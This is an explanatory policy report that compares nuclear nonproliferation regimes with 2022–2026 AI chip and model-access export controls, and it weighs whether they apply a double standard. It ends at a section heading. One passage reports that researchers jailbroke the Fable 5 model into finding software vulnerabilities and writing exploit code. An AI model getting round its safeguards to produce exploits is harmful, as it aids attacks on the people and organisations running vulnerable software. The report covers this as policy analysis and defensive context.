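# Double-standard charges against nuclear nonproliferation and what they imply for AI controls

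## How the nuclear treaty, the supplier groups and CoCom divide states

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to states that do not have them. It rests mainly on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, and on groups of exporting states that agree which nuclear goods to withhold from others. A Cold War committee known as CoCom similarly restricted exports of a much wider range of Western technology. These arrangements sort states into groups with different rights and duties. Governments in the less favoured groups, above all India's, have long called this a double standard, meaning a difference in treatment that no relevant difference between the states justifies. Governments now also restrict advanced AI chips and access to some AI models, and researchers have turned to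 nuclear controls as a precedent. Whether the double-standard charge is fair depends first on what the rules require of each group.

### Two classes of party

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the core of the NPT, in language that left room for NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements. Non-nuclear states then pressed for a commitment on disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Article IX(3) of the text published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and set off a nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Under the treaty,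 every other state is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has nuclear weapons.

Because membership in the group of five depends on a date in the past, nothing a state does later can move it into the group. Changing the date would take an amendment, which under Article VIII needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state, so any one of the five can block it. The list of parties in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) shows that China and France acceded only in 1992, more than two decades after the treaty had reserved nuclear-weapon-state status for them.

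Articles I and II of the nuclear treaty set different duties for states with and without nuclear weapons. Under Article I, each of the five nuclear-weapon states promises not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Under Article II, each non-nuclear-weapon party promises not to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them. Neither article stops the five from keeping their weapons or building more. Because the ban on assistance covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states, the five may also help one another with weapon design.

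Article III also requires each non-nuclear-weapon party to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards cover all nuclear material in the state's peaceful nuclear activities. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty under the treaty, though they have accepted some inspections voluntarily. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes the procedure. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then visit the declared sites, measure the material, check the layout of the buildings and keep the sites under surveillance. They depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites.

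Inspections were weak for a long time. The original system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq, a party to the treaty since 1969, came close to a weapon despite being inspected. The remedy was the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that lets inspectors investigate suspect sites much more readily. Baker finds no known major failure where a state has both the original inspection agreement and the protocol in force. The protocol also imposes a heavier burden, and it too was meant to check the compliance of non-nuclear-weapon states.

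In return, the treaty offers peaceful technology. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", so long as they keep to Articles I and II. Parties also agree to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, and those able to do so are to help others, taking account of the needs of developing areas. Article V also offers cheap access to the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, a provision that the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* calls effectively obsolete.

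Article VI deals with the weapons that already exist. Each party, nuclear-armed or not, undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race at an early date and to bring about nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. The article sets no deadline for disarmament and provides for no inspection. The five nuclear-weapon states are therefore bound only to make an effort to disarm, while non-nuclear states must forgo nuclear weapons and accept IAEA checks. The parties have quarrelled for decades over whether the five have made that effort.

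Article X lets any party leave the treaty if it decides for itself that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and state what those events are. Every party has this right, but the five recognised nuclear-weapon states can enlarge their arsenals as members, while a non-nuclear state that wants a weapon must leave first or cheat.

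Iran, a party to the NPT since 1970, is considering withdrawing from it. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. In September the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, told Al Jazeera that the decision would depend on US behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that members of parliament were debating an exit by mid-November. On 23 November a foreign ministry spokesman said that Iran had not decided and remained committed to its obligations, according to RT's *МИД Ирана* (2026).

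The second half of Article X called for a conference, twenty-five years after the treaty entered into force, to decide by majority whether it should run indefinitely or for a further fixed period or periods. On 11 May 1995 the parties chose indefinite extension. That was the only scheduled occasion on which a majority could have limited the treaty's duration. The parties still hold a review conference every five years, but it seeks agreement by consensus. The 2026 conference, like the two before it, ended without an agreed document, and the next is due in 2031.

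### The states outside

Four states have never joined the nuclear treaty: India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan. North Korea's departure is disputed. The first three have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not acknowledge its own. Under the treaty's 1967 cut-off, they could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, which would mean dismantling their arsenals and putting their nuclear material under safeguards. Only South Africa has done this, giving up its weapons and joining in 1991.

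India matters most to the history of the charge because it is the best-known advocate of the charge and its 1974 test set off the next round of controls. Pakistan is in the same legal position, but it has also had to answer for a poor proliferation record in seeking admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Israel is the only Middle Eastern state outside the treaty, and the region has its own heading in the review conference's draft documents. South Sudan, independent since 2011, has not acceded either, but it has no nuclear weapons, and staying out does not prove that a state wants them. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *South Sudan* urges the country to join the treaty and conclude a safeguards agreement.

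North Korea joined the nuclear treaty in 1985. It announced its withdrawal on 12 March 1993, then suspended the decision one day before it was due to take effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, effective the next day, arguing that it had already given notice in 1993. The Arms Control Association reports no definitive legal opinion on whether the withdrawal was valid, so counts of the treaty's members vary between 190 and 191. The case shows how a state can build up nuclear technology as a member and then claim to have left.

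### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India made the plutonium for its 1974 device in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States. Reitmann (2025), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, traces the group to meetings that seven major suppliers began in London in 1975 because existing export controls had failed to prevent this. Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* names six of them as Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the seventh was the Soviet Union. An older body, the Zangger Committee, already listed goods that should be exported only under safeguards, but it admitted only NPT members, and France was then outside the treaty. By 1978 the seven had adopted their own guidelines, with a list of goods and conditions of supply. In 1992, after it emerged that Iraq had diverted imports to a secret weapons programme, the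 group added dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It also made "full-scope" safeguards a condition of nuclear supply, so a non-nuclear-weapon state now had to place all its nuclear activities under inspection, not only the part it was importing.

The group has 48 member governments, and Unbound Medicine's *Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)* lists all five nuclear-weapon states among them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's overview, *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, lists three factors that count towards admission: the ability to supply the listed goods, working export controls, and compliance with the NPT or an equivalent agreement. Members decide on both rules and admissions by consensus, so a single objection can keep a candidate out. China has led the opposition to India's entry since 2016. The guidelines are not legally binding. Each government writes them into national law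 and issues its own licences, and nobody verifies that it applies them correctly. Members tell one another about refusals, and a government considering a sale that another has refused is supposed to consult that government first. The group can also waive its rules by consensus, as it did for India's civilian nuclear trade in 2008.

### CoCom

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, had an openly adversarial purpose. The United States and its allies created it in late 1949 to coordinate an embargo on strategic goods for the Communist bloc, and it began work on 1 January 1950. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study for the US Congress, lists the first members as the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Eight more had joined by 1953, including West Germany and Japan, and Australia and Spain later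 brought the total to 17. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the reasoning was military. NATO could not match the Warsaw Pact in troops and conventional weapons and relied on better technology instead, so it had to keep that technology, including commercial goods with a military use, from the other side.

CoCom had no founding treaty, and perhaps no written agreement. It kept three lists, for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. The industrial list caused most of the argument because it covered goods such as computers and jet engines. Delegates met every week in Paris to consider exceptions for individual sales, and any member could block one. Members also decided by consensus which countries to embargo. That list hardly changed over four decades, though from 1985 they applied looser limits to China than to the Soviet Union. CoCom could not enforce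 its decisions. In the early years the United States helped by threatening, by law, to end aid to allies that shipped embargoed goods, though it never carried out the threat. CoCom dissolved on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, grew out of talks among 28 countries and covers conventional arms and dual-use goods (Arms Control Association, *The Wassenaar Arrangement*, 1997).

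### A treaty and a club

A treaty creates duties only for states that accept it. Iran is barred from building a nuclear weapon because it ratified the NPT, and it can end that obligation by withdrawing under Article X. Members of a supplier group, by contrast, restrict their own exporters, which any government may do without the buyer's agreement. An excluded state cannot buy the goods, even if it has broken no promise or never made one. It has no vote on the control list and no agreement to withdraw from. Leaving the NPT would probably worsen Iran's position with the suppliers, because it would lose the full-scope safeguards agreement they require.

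The two forms are less distinct than this suggests. Article III(2) of the NPT obliges every party to require safeguards when it exports nuclear material or specialised equipment to "any non-nuclear-weapon State", with no mention of membership. Under the 1967 definition, that phrase includes India, Pakistan and Israel, so the treaty also affects states that never signed it, by restricting what its members may sell them. States can also consent to a supplier policy after it is adopted. NTI notes that the NPT conference endorsed full-scope safeguards as a condition of sale in 1995, three years after the suppliers had adopted the policy. And many governments outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group copy its guidelines into their own law, though they have no say in writing them. Reitmann suggests they do so partly because a 2004 UN Security Council resolution obliges all states to have export controls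 against weapons of mass destruction.

CoCom offered its targets little beyond case-by-case exceptions, but neutral countries such as Switzerland and Finland received easier American licensing in return for controlling re-exports.

| | NPT | Nuclear Suppliers Group | CoCom (1950–1994) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the rules bind | All parties, with the weapons ban and mandatory safeguards only for non-nuclear-weapon states | Member governments, politically; the conditions fall on buyers inside and outside the group | Member governments, informally; the embargo fell on Communist states |
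| Who is exempt | The five nuclear-weapon states, from the ban and from mandatory safeguards | The five, from the full-scope safeguards condition; India since 2008 | Members, who were not embargo targets |
| Who wrote the rules | The United States and the Soviet Union, with additions from non-nuclear states | Seven suppliers at first; now 48 governments by consensus | The United States and its allies, by consensus |
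| What the excluded were offered | Peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament negotiations | Nuclear trade on the group's conditions | Case-by-case exceptions; licensing benefits for cooperative neutrals |

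## What governments have restricted in AI since 2022

No treaty divides states into those that may have advanced AI and those that may not. The existing restrictions are closer to the supplier groups' export controls. The United States has imposed most of them, usually alone, and China proposed some of its own in October 2026. Chip controls cover the specialised processors that train and run AI models, and the machines for making those processors. Access controls limit who may use a finished model. Development limits, which so far exist only as bills and proposals, would stop companies from building more capable models.

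In practice, these kinds of restriction overlap. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of chips, so a state that denies chips to a rival also limits what the rival can develop, while its own companies continue developing models.

### Chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for sending the most powerful AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, issued the rule as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule also covers equipment for making advanced chips and restricts the help that Americans may give to Chinese chip production. Some provisions apply to goods made outside the United States with American technology. Officials review most licence applications with a presumption of denial.

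The exemption depends on ownership. A factory in China can still obtain chipmaking equipment, case by case, if its owner is headquartered in the United States or a listed friendly country, while a Chinese-owned factory faces the presumption of denial. The chip licence requirement also left out "deemed exports", the legal term for releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States.

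BIS gave military and human-rights reasons for the chip rule. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous weapons and the design of nuclear weapons and missiles, and monitor its citizens. Older controls had mostly applied where an exporter knew of a forbidden use. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defence industry, made such uses hard to identify, so it required licences for some activities even where nobody could determine the end use. BIS also cited an intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. The chip rule was thus partly an attempt to slow a build-up that the NPT allows.

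In the rule, BIS describes the controls as unilateral and says it will switch to multilateral controls if a relevant group of states adopts them. The controls therefore began with less international backing than CoCom's lists had.

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the controls to nearly the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy chips with few limits. States under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained shut out, as did Macau. The remaining countries, which made up most of the world, each received a quota. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* puts the quota at 50,000 advanced processors per country, which a government could double by signing an agreement with Washington.

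The quotas also restricted some companies more than others. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a company headquartered in a top-tier country could apply for a "universal" authorisation for its data centres, and chips it installed under that authorisation in a middle-tier country would not count against that country's quota. A company headquartered in a middle-tier country could apply only for a "national" authorisation, with a separate allocation for each host country. An American cloud company could therefore have built data centres in India more freely than an Indian company could.

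BIS said it wanted to reduce the risks from "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models and the largest computing clusters. The rule also controlled the export of some models' weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with the model's architecture they are enough to run it. The control applied only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* describes the scheme as relying on the lead that companies in the United States and a few allied countries then held.

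India was in the middle tier. Just Security's *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability Is Testing the Limits of U.S.-India Tech Cooperation* compares this with India's status as a "Major Defense Partner", which had given it licence-free access to many American military and dual-use technologies since 2018. Washington said it was worried that the chips might reach adversaries through India.

The tiers never took full effect. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Commerce Department said that the rule had stifled American innovation and would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. Those countries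 might have made a similar objection.

Officials promised a replacement, but Just Security found in 2026 that none had come. It reported that BIS was instead reviewing licence applications one at a time, with no published criteria and a fifth fewer staff than a year earlier. Approvals that had taken weeks were taking months. Countries in India's position are no longer formally ranked, but they also have no quota to rely on.

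The United States has both tightened and loosened its chip controls on China. In October 2023 BIS tightened the thresholds to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below them. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, and that summer it agreed to allow sales in return for a share of the revenue. In January 2026 it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. Later in 2026 President Trump took Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a meeting with President Xi Jinping to seek a deal that would give China more American chips. Just Security notes that Secretary of State Marco Rubio made India no such offer when he visited New Delhi. India was still waiting for licences at that point, although it was a declared partner of the United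 States and China a declared adversary.

The nuclear comparison is already part of this dispute. The Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian policy institute, quotes Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, likening the sale of AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The institute itself complains that countries such as India belong to the chip supply chain and must live with the outcome, yet "have no say in it".

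### A company's own list

The first important restriction on the use of a frontier model came from its developer. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, according to TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits*. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, and Anthropic at first judged it too dangerous for general release (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The company instead gave it to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix weaknesses in widely used software before attackers did.

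Those organisations were mostly American. Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* counted 40 companies in the early group. The launch partners listed in IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, are all based in the United States. India's software-industry association, Nasscom, asked Anthropic to include it, and the Indian government raised the matter with Washington. Jaishankar and Bean's *Overcoming Hurdles in U.S.-India AI Infrastructure Cooperation* reports that India was among the first countries to receive expanded access, in early June. The same month, the US government closed the next version to all foreigners.

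### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without an individual licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says this included the company's own foreign employees. The order exempted US citizens and permanent residents.

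This was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for something. Lutnick relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation against exports that might serve foreign military intelligence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it was new for Commerce to treat an AI model as a controlled item and to treat remote use of the model as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had taken the opposite view of software that customers use over the internet.

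Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the second step is doubtful. Under the regulations, a deemed export requires the "release" of technology, typically its source code. A person using Fable sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the weights or the code. The best counter-argument concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If this works well enough, selling answers transfers part of the technology. But the regulations do not treat compiled software as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

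The essay also finds that the order was broader than the military-intelligence regulation, which bears on the double-standard charge. The regulation concerns a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the order barred every foreigner, so a British hospital and a Chinese intelligence service faced the same prohibition. One could defend the broader bar by arguing that an adversary's agents can pose as customers from a friendly country. But the same agents could pose as Americans, so this is a weak reason to bar foreigners and not Americans.

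The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

### The reasons on each side

Lutnick's letter referred to an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter gave no evidence for that risk. Officials separately told Anthropic that they knew of a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Anthropic later learned that the source was a report by Amazon researchers, who had induced Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

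Anthropic replied that no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process with clear and transparent rules. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic has a stake in these findings, though more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. The findings also concern only what the Amazon researchers obtained. The case was stronger for restricting Mythos 5, the version without Fable's safeguards, which Anthropic itself describes as better than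 any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about equal treatment. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what "principled distinctions, if any" the department was drawing among advanced models, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and whether officials had tested them all against one standard. The suspected double standard is in how the department treats different developers' products, regardless of the users' nationality.

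Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and a different Commerce Department body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for such assessments. S&P Global (2026) reports that he acknowledged the order had not gone through interagency review, which he said the law did not require for this kind of letter.

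### From a ban on foreigners to a list of partners

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the approved users as a set of US organisations, so a French engineer at one of them could use Mythos 5, but a French company could not. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed blocked.

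The government put similar pressure on OpenAI, another leading American developer, asking it to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reported. OpenAI complied and called the arrangement a short-term step.

The Commerce Department ended its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which the company said blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, faster warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations, and the company was still negotiating with the government over foreign partners.

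The order lasted 18 days, but the power used to issue it remains. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme that lets developers show the government a model up to 30 days before release and agree on "trusted partners" for early use. A congressman asked Kessler what would make the next developer take part in the scheme. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

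### Reactions in India and Europe

India was Anthropic's second-largest market, and the cut-off strengthened those who wanted an Indian alternative. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes proposals for a fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year, and calls to rely on open-source and Chinese models. Kapoor and Zutshi, two Indian commentators, compared the cut-off with the years when other states denied India nuclear technology and it built its own. They argued that a government will put its own interests first and that "being a customer is not the same as having control", but they did not call the American decision unjust.

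Indian officials asked the United States for reliable access to technology. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, raised the matter in Washington during a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative for technology supply chains that do not depend on China. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he said, according to Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout*. On 25 June he announced that US officials had assured him that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off", Seth (2026) reports in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*.

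The assurance is narrow. Krishnan called it an "understanding" and cited no written text. It covers the access India already has, but not access to the next model. He also said that access would not be an issue "for trusted partners", which leaves Washington to decide who counts as one. The day after he spoke, Lutnick reserved the right, in his second letter, to remove any organisation from the Mythos list. In Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*, Krishnan concluded that a country needs at least three or four trusted suppliers of any important technology.

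India was still negotiating for Glasswing access on 3 July, after the controls had ended. Krishnan told an industry meeting that existing models could handle 60 to 70 per cent of the security testing India wanted, and that the testing had already begun. Gupta (2026) adds in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* that the ministry was also speeding up work on Indian frontier models.

European officials openly objected to discrimination. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, called the security problem real and shared, but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", as quoted in Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). The next day the commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's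 *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). Both complained that the order treated allies like adversaries, but neither rejected unequal access in itself. An exemption for allies would have resolved their complaint.

National politicians went further and called for European "AI sovereignty". AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) names among them Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella of France and Geert Wilders of the Netherlands, who disagree on most other issues. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treated the order as a step towards making it normal for a state to cut foreigners off from digital services. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European experts mostly agreed the order was a wake-up call but disagreed on what to do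 next.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 14 bans and 26 restrictions. The draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on the state's key sensitive data, and from AI agents that serve defence, central government work or critical information networks. Exporters could still send restricted technologies abroad if they followed the rules.

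According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China's draft covers running a model that contains restricted technology on computers abroad, but not access through a programming interface. With such access, the model stays on the provider's machines and the customer receives only its answers. A foreign customer could therefore keep using a Chinese model, but the Chinese government could still have it switched off. The June order in the United States did restrict access through a programming interface.

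The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it targeted no specific country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. Analysts consulted by Global Times cited national security and the need to stop core technologies from leaking abroad. On paper, the list is more even-handed than the American chip rule, which names China, because it applies to every foreign buyer. But it does not restrict Chinese users, and a licensing office can still favour some applicants. The list remains a draft, but EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since the day of the announcement.

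### What a barred user can download

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and no government can then recall it. The best of these models are Chinese, and they trail the strongest public American models by some months. Distillation helps keep the gap small. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* describes it as almost certain that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek used distillation to catch up with American models.

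An access control on a frontier model therefore mostly delays the spread of its capabilities. A delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it to repair software, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. A state denied access loses most where only the newest model is good enough, as in the part of India's security testing that existing models could not handle. Chip controls are harder to escape by downloading a model, because the model still needs processors to run, and many of them to serve a whole country. China's draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases, so the models now available for download would stay available.

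## When unequal rules amount to a double standard

The four members of Congress who complained about the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models suspected a double standard in the strict sense, meaning that officials had treated similar cases differently. European critics objected that Washington had treated allies like adversaries, which is closer to the reverse problem of treating different cases the same way.

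### Like cases and relevant differences

Lewis (2025), in *International Law and State Allegations of Double Standards*, built a working definition from more than 900 statements that governments made in the UN General Assembly between 2000 and 2024. Someone who alleges a double standard claims that similar actors or situations have been treated unequally without a principled basis. The unequal treatment is usually easy to show, and in the NPT it is written into the text. Most of the argument is about whether a relevant difference between the states justifies the unequal treatment.

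The rule to "treat like cases as like" goes back to Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) explains that this rule is empty until someone specifies which features make two cases alike. Brazil and France are both sovereign states with a right to defend themselves, but only France had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. People who accept all these facts can still disagree about whether the NPT applies a double standard, because they disagree about which fact should count.

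### Tannenwald's test

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013), distinguishes justice from fairness, though the word "unfair" usually covers a lack of either. She defines justice as an equitable spread of benefits and burdens, and fairness as a lack of bias, so that like cases are treated alike. A regime can have one without the other. If every state paid the same fee for inspections, the fee would be fair in her sense but probably unjust, because it would burden poor states more.

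Tannenwald argues that international rules can require different things of different states as long as the inequality has a principled basis. The NPT's basis, in her view, is a bargain in which most states give up nuclear weapons and the five that have them agree to pursue disarmament. If the self-interest of a powerful few replaces the bargain, she expects the rules to lose their legitimacy.

A licensing law justifies unequal treatment by a difference between people, such as a doctor's training. The NPT's cut-off date identifies the states that had already tested a bomb, but it is no evidence that they would be more careful with one. The treaty's justification therefore rests on the bargain between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and it weakens if one side stops keeping its part. American chip controls on China come with no comparable bargain, so their defenders have to point to a relevant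 difference between China and other buyers.

Tannenwald lists four grievances among the non-nuclear states:

- Nuclear deterrence protects some states and not others. The line here is not the treaty's own, because NATO members without nuclear weapons shelter behind their allies' arsenals, while states outside any alliance have only law and norms to protect them.
- The IAEA checks that non-nuclear states keep their promise, but no institution monitors disarmament. Non-nuclear states regularly propose one, and the nuclear powers refuse.
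- Safeguards are unequal, and the five open only a tiny fraction of their facilities to inspectors.
- Suppliers are narrowing the right to peaceful technology by pressing states to give up uranium enrichment, which can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material.

She classes the complaints about enforcement and inspection as procedural, and those about protection and technology as distributive. Fixing the procedure would not necessarily change the distribution, because the five recognized nuclear-weapon states could accept the same safeguards on their civilian reactors as everyone else and still keep all their warheads.

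Tannenwald sees a common disappointment behind the grievances. Non-nuclear states accepted the treaty as a "transformation regime" that would lead to a world without nuclear weapons. They now see it as a "status quo regime" that manages those weapons in the interests of the states that own them. She grants that the United States and Russia had made deep cuts since the Cold War. But the Obama administration committed to expensive modernisation of the American arsenal while ratifying a modest reductions treaty with Russia, and Britain and France signed a fifty-year pact to cooperate on maintaining their stockpiles. She thinks the inequality may last a long time but must eventually end.

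The failed 2026 review conference partly supports this diagnosis. Inter Press Service (2026) reports that the final draft weakened much of the language on the nuclear states' obligations, including disarmament. But the parties also clashed over Iran's nuclear programme and the conflict in the Middle East, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

### Five complaints

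Critics of nuclear controls often make five complaints together: the rules are unequal, powerful states broke a promise, their friends get exemptions, the states bound by the rules had no say in making them, and the rules withhold civilian benefits. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

In *Just and Unjust Proliferation* (2020), the political scientist Gary Bass gives the example of morphine, which only licensed doctors may prescribe. This rule is unequal, but that is no reason to change it. In a democracy, patients can vote for the legislature that made the rule, and they can get morphine when they need it. Nobody has broken a promise to them or given licences to unqualified friends.

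A promise can be broken even when the rule it concerns applies equally to everyone. In 2010 the NPT's parties agreed to hold a conference by 2012 on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, but it did not take place. The proposed zone would have put the same ban on every state in the region, Arab governments had helped negotiate the plan, and no state would have had to give up a civilian reactor. Egypt still had grounds for complaint, and they would have been just as strong if the state that stayed away had no powerful allies. It is less clear who broke the promise. Tannenwald records that the Arab League blamed the United States for not delivering Israel's participation, while American officials blamed Arab governments for refusing to talk to Israel directly.

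Japan helped to found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has a vote in it and can buy nuclear goods. Even if Japan thinks full-scope safeguards are a sound condition for every buyer except the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, it could still object to the group's 2008 waiver for India, which allowed India to trade without meeting the condition that Japan had met.

Harald Müller, then head of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, wrote in the Hiroshima Report that the UN Security Council's 2004 resolution on export controls turned the suppliers' rules into universal law. A government may think this law treats states equally, makes sense and does not harm its economy, and still object that only the Council's fifteen members had a vote on it.

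States can also miss out on civilian benefits under equal rules. Tannenwald notes that the chemical and biological weapons treaties impose the same ban on all their parties. Yet Müller finds that in every regime for weapons of mass destruction, states disagree over how much help developing countries should receive with peaceful uses of the technology.

### Hypocrisy and bad motives

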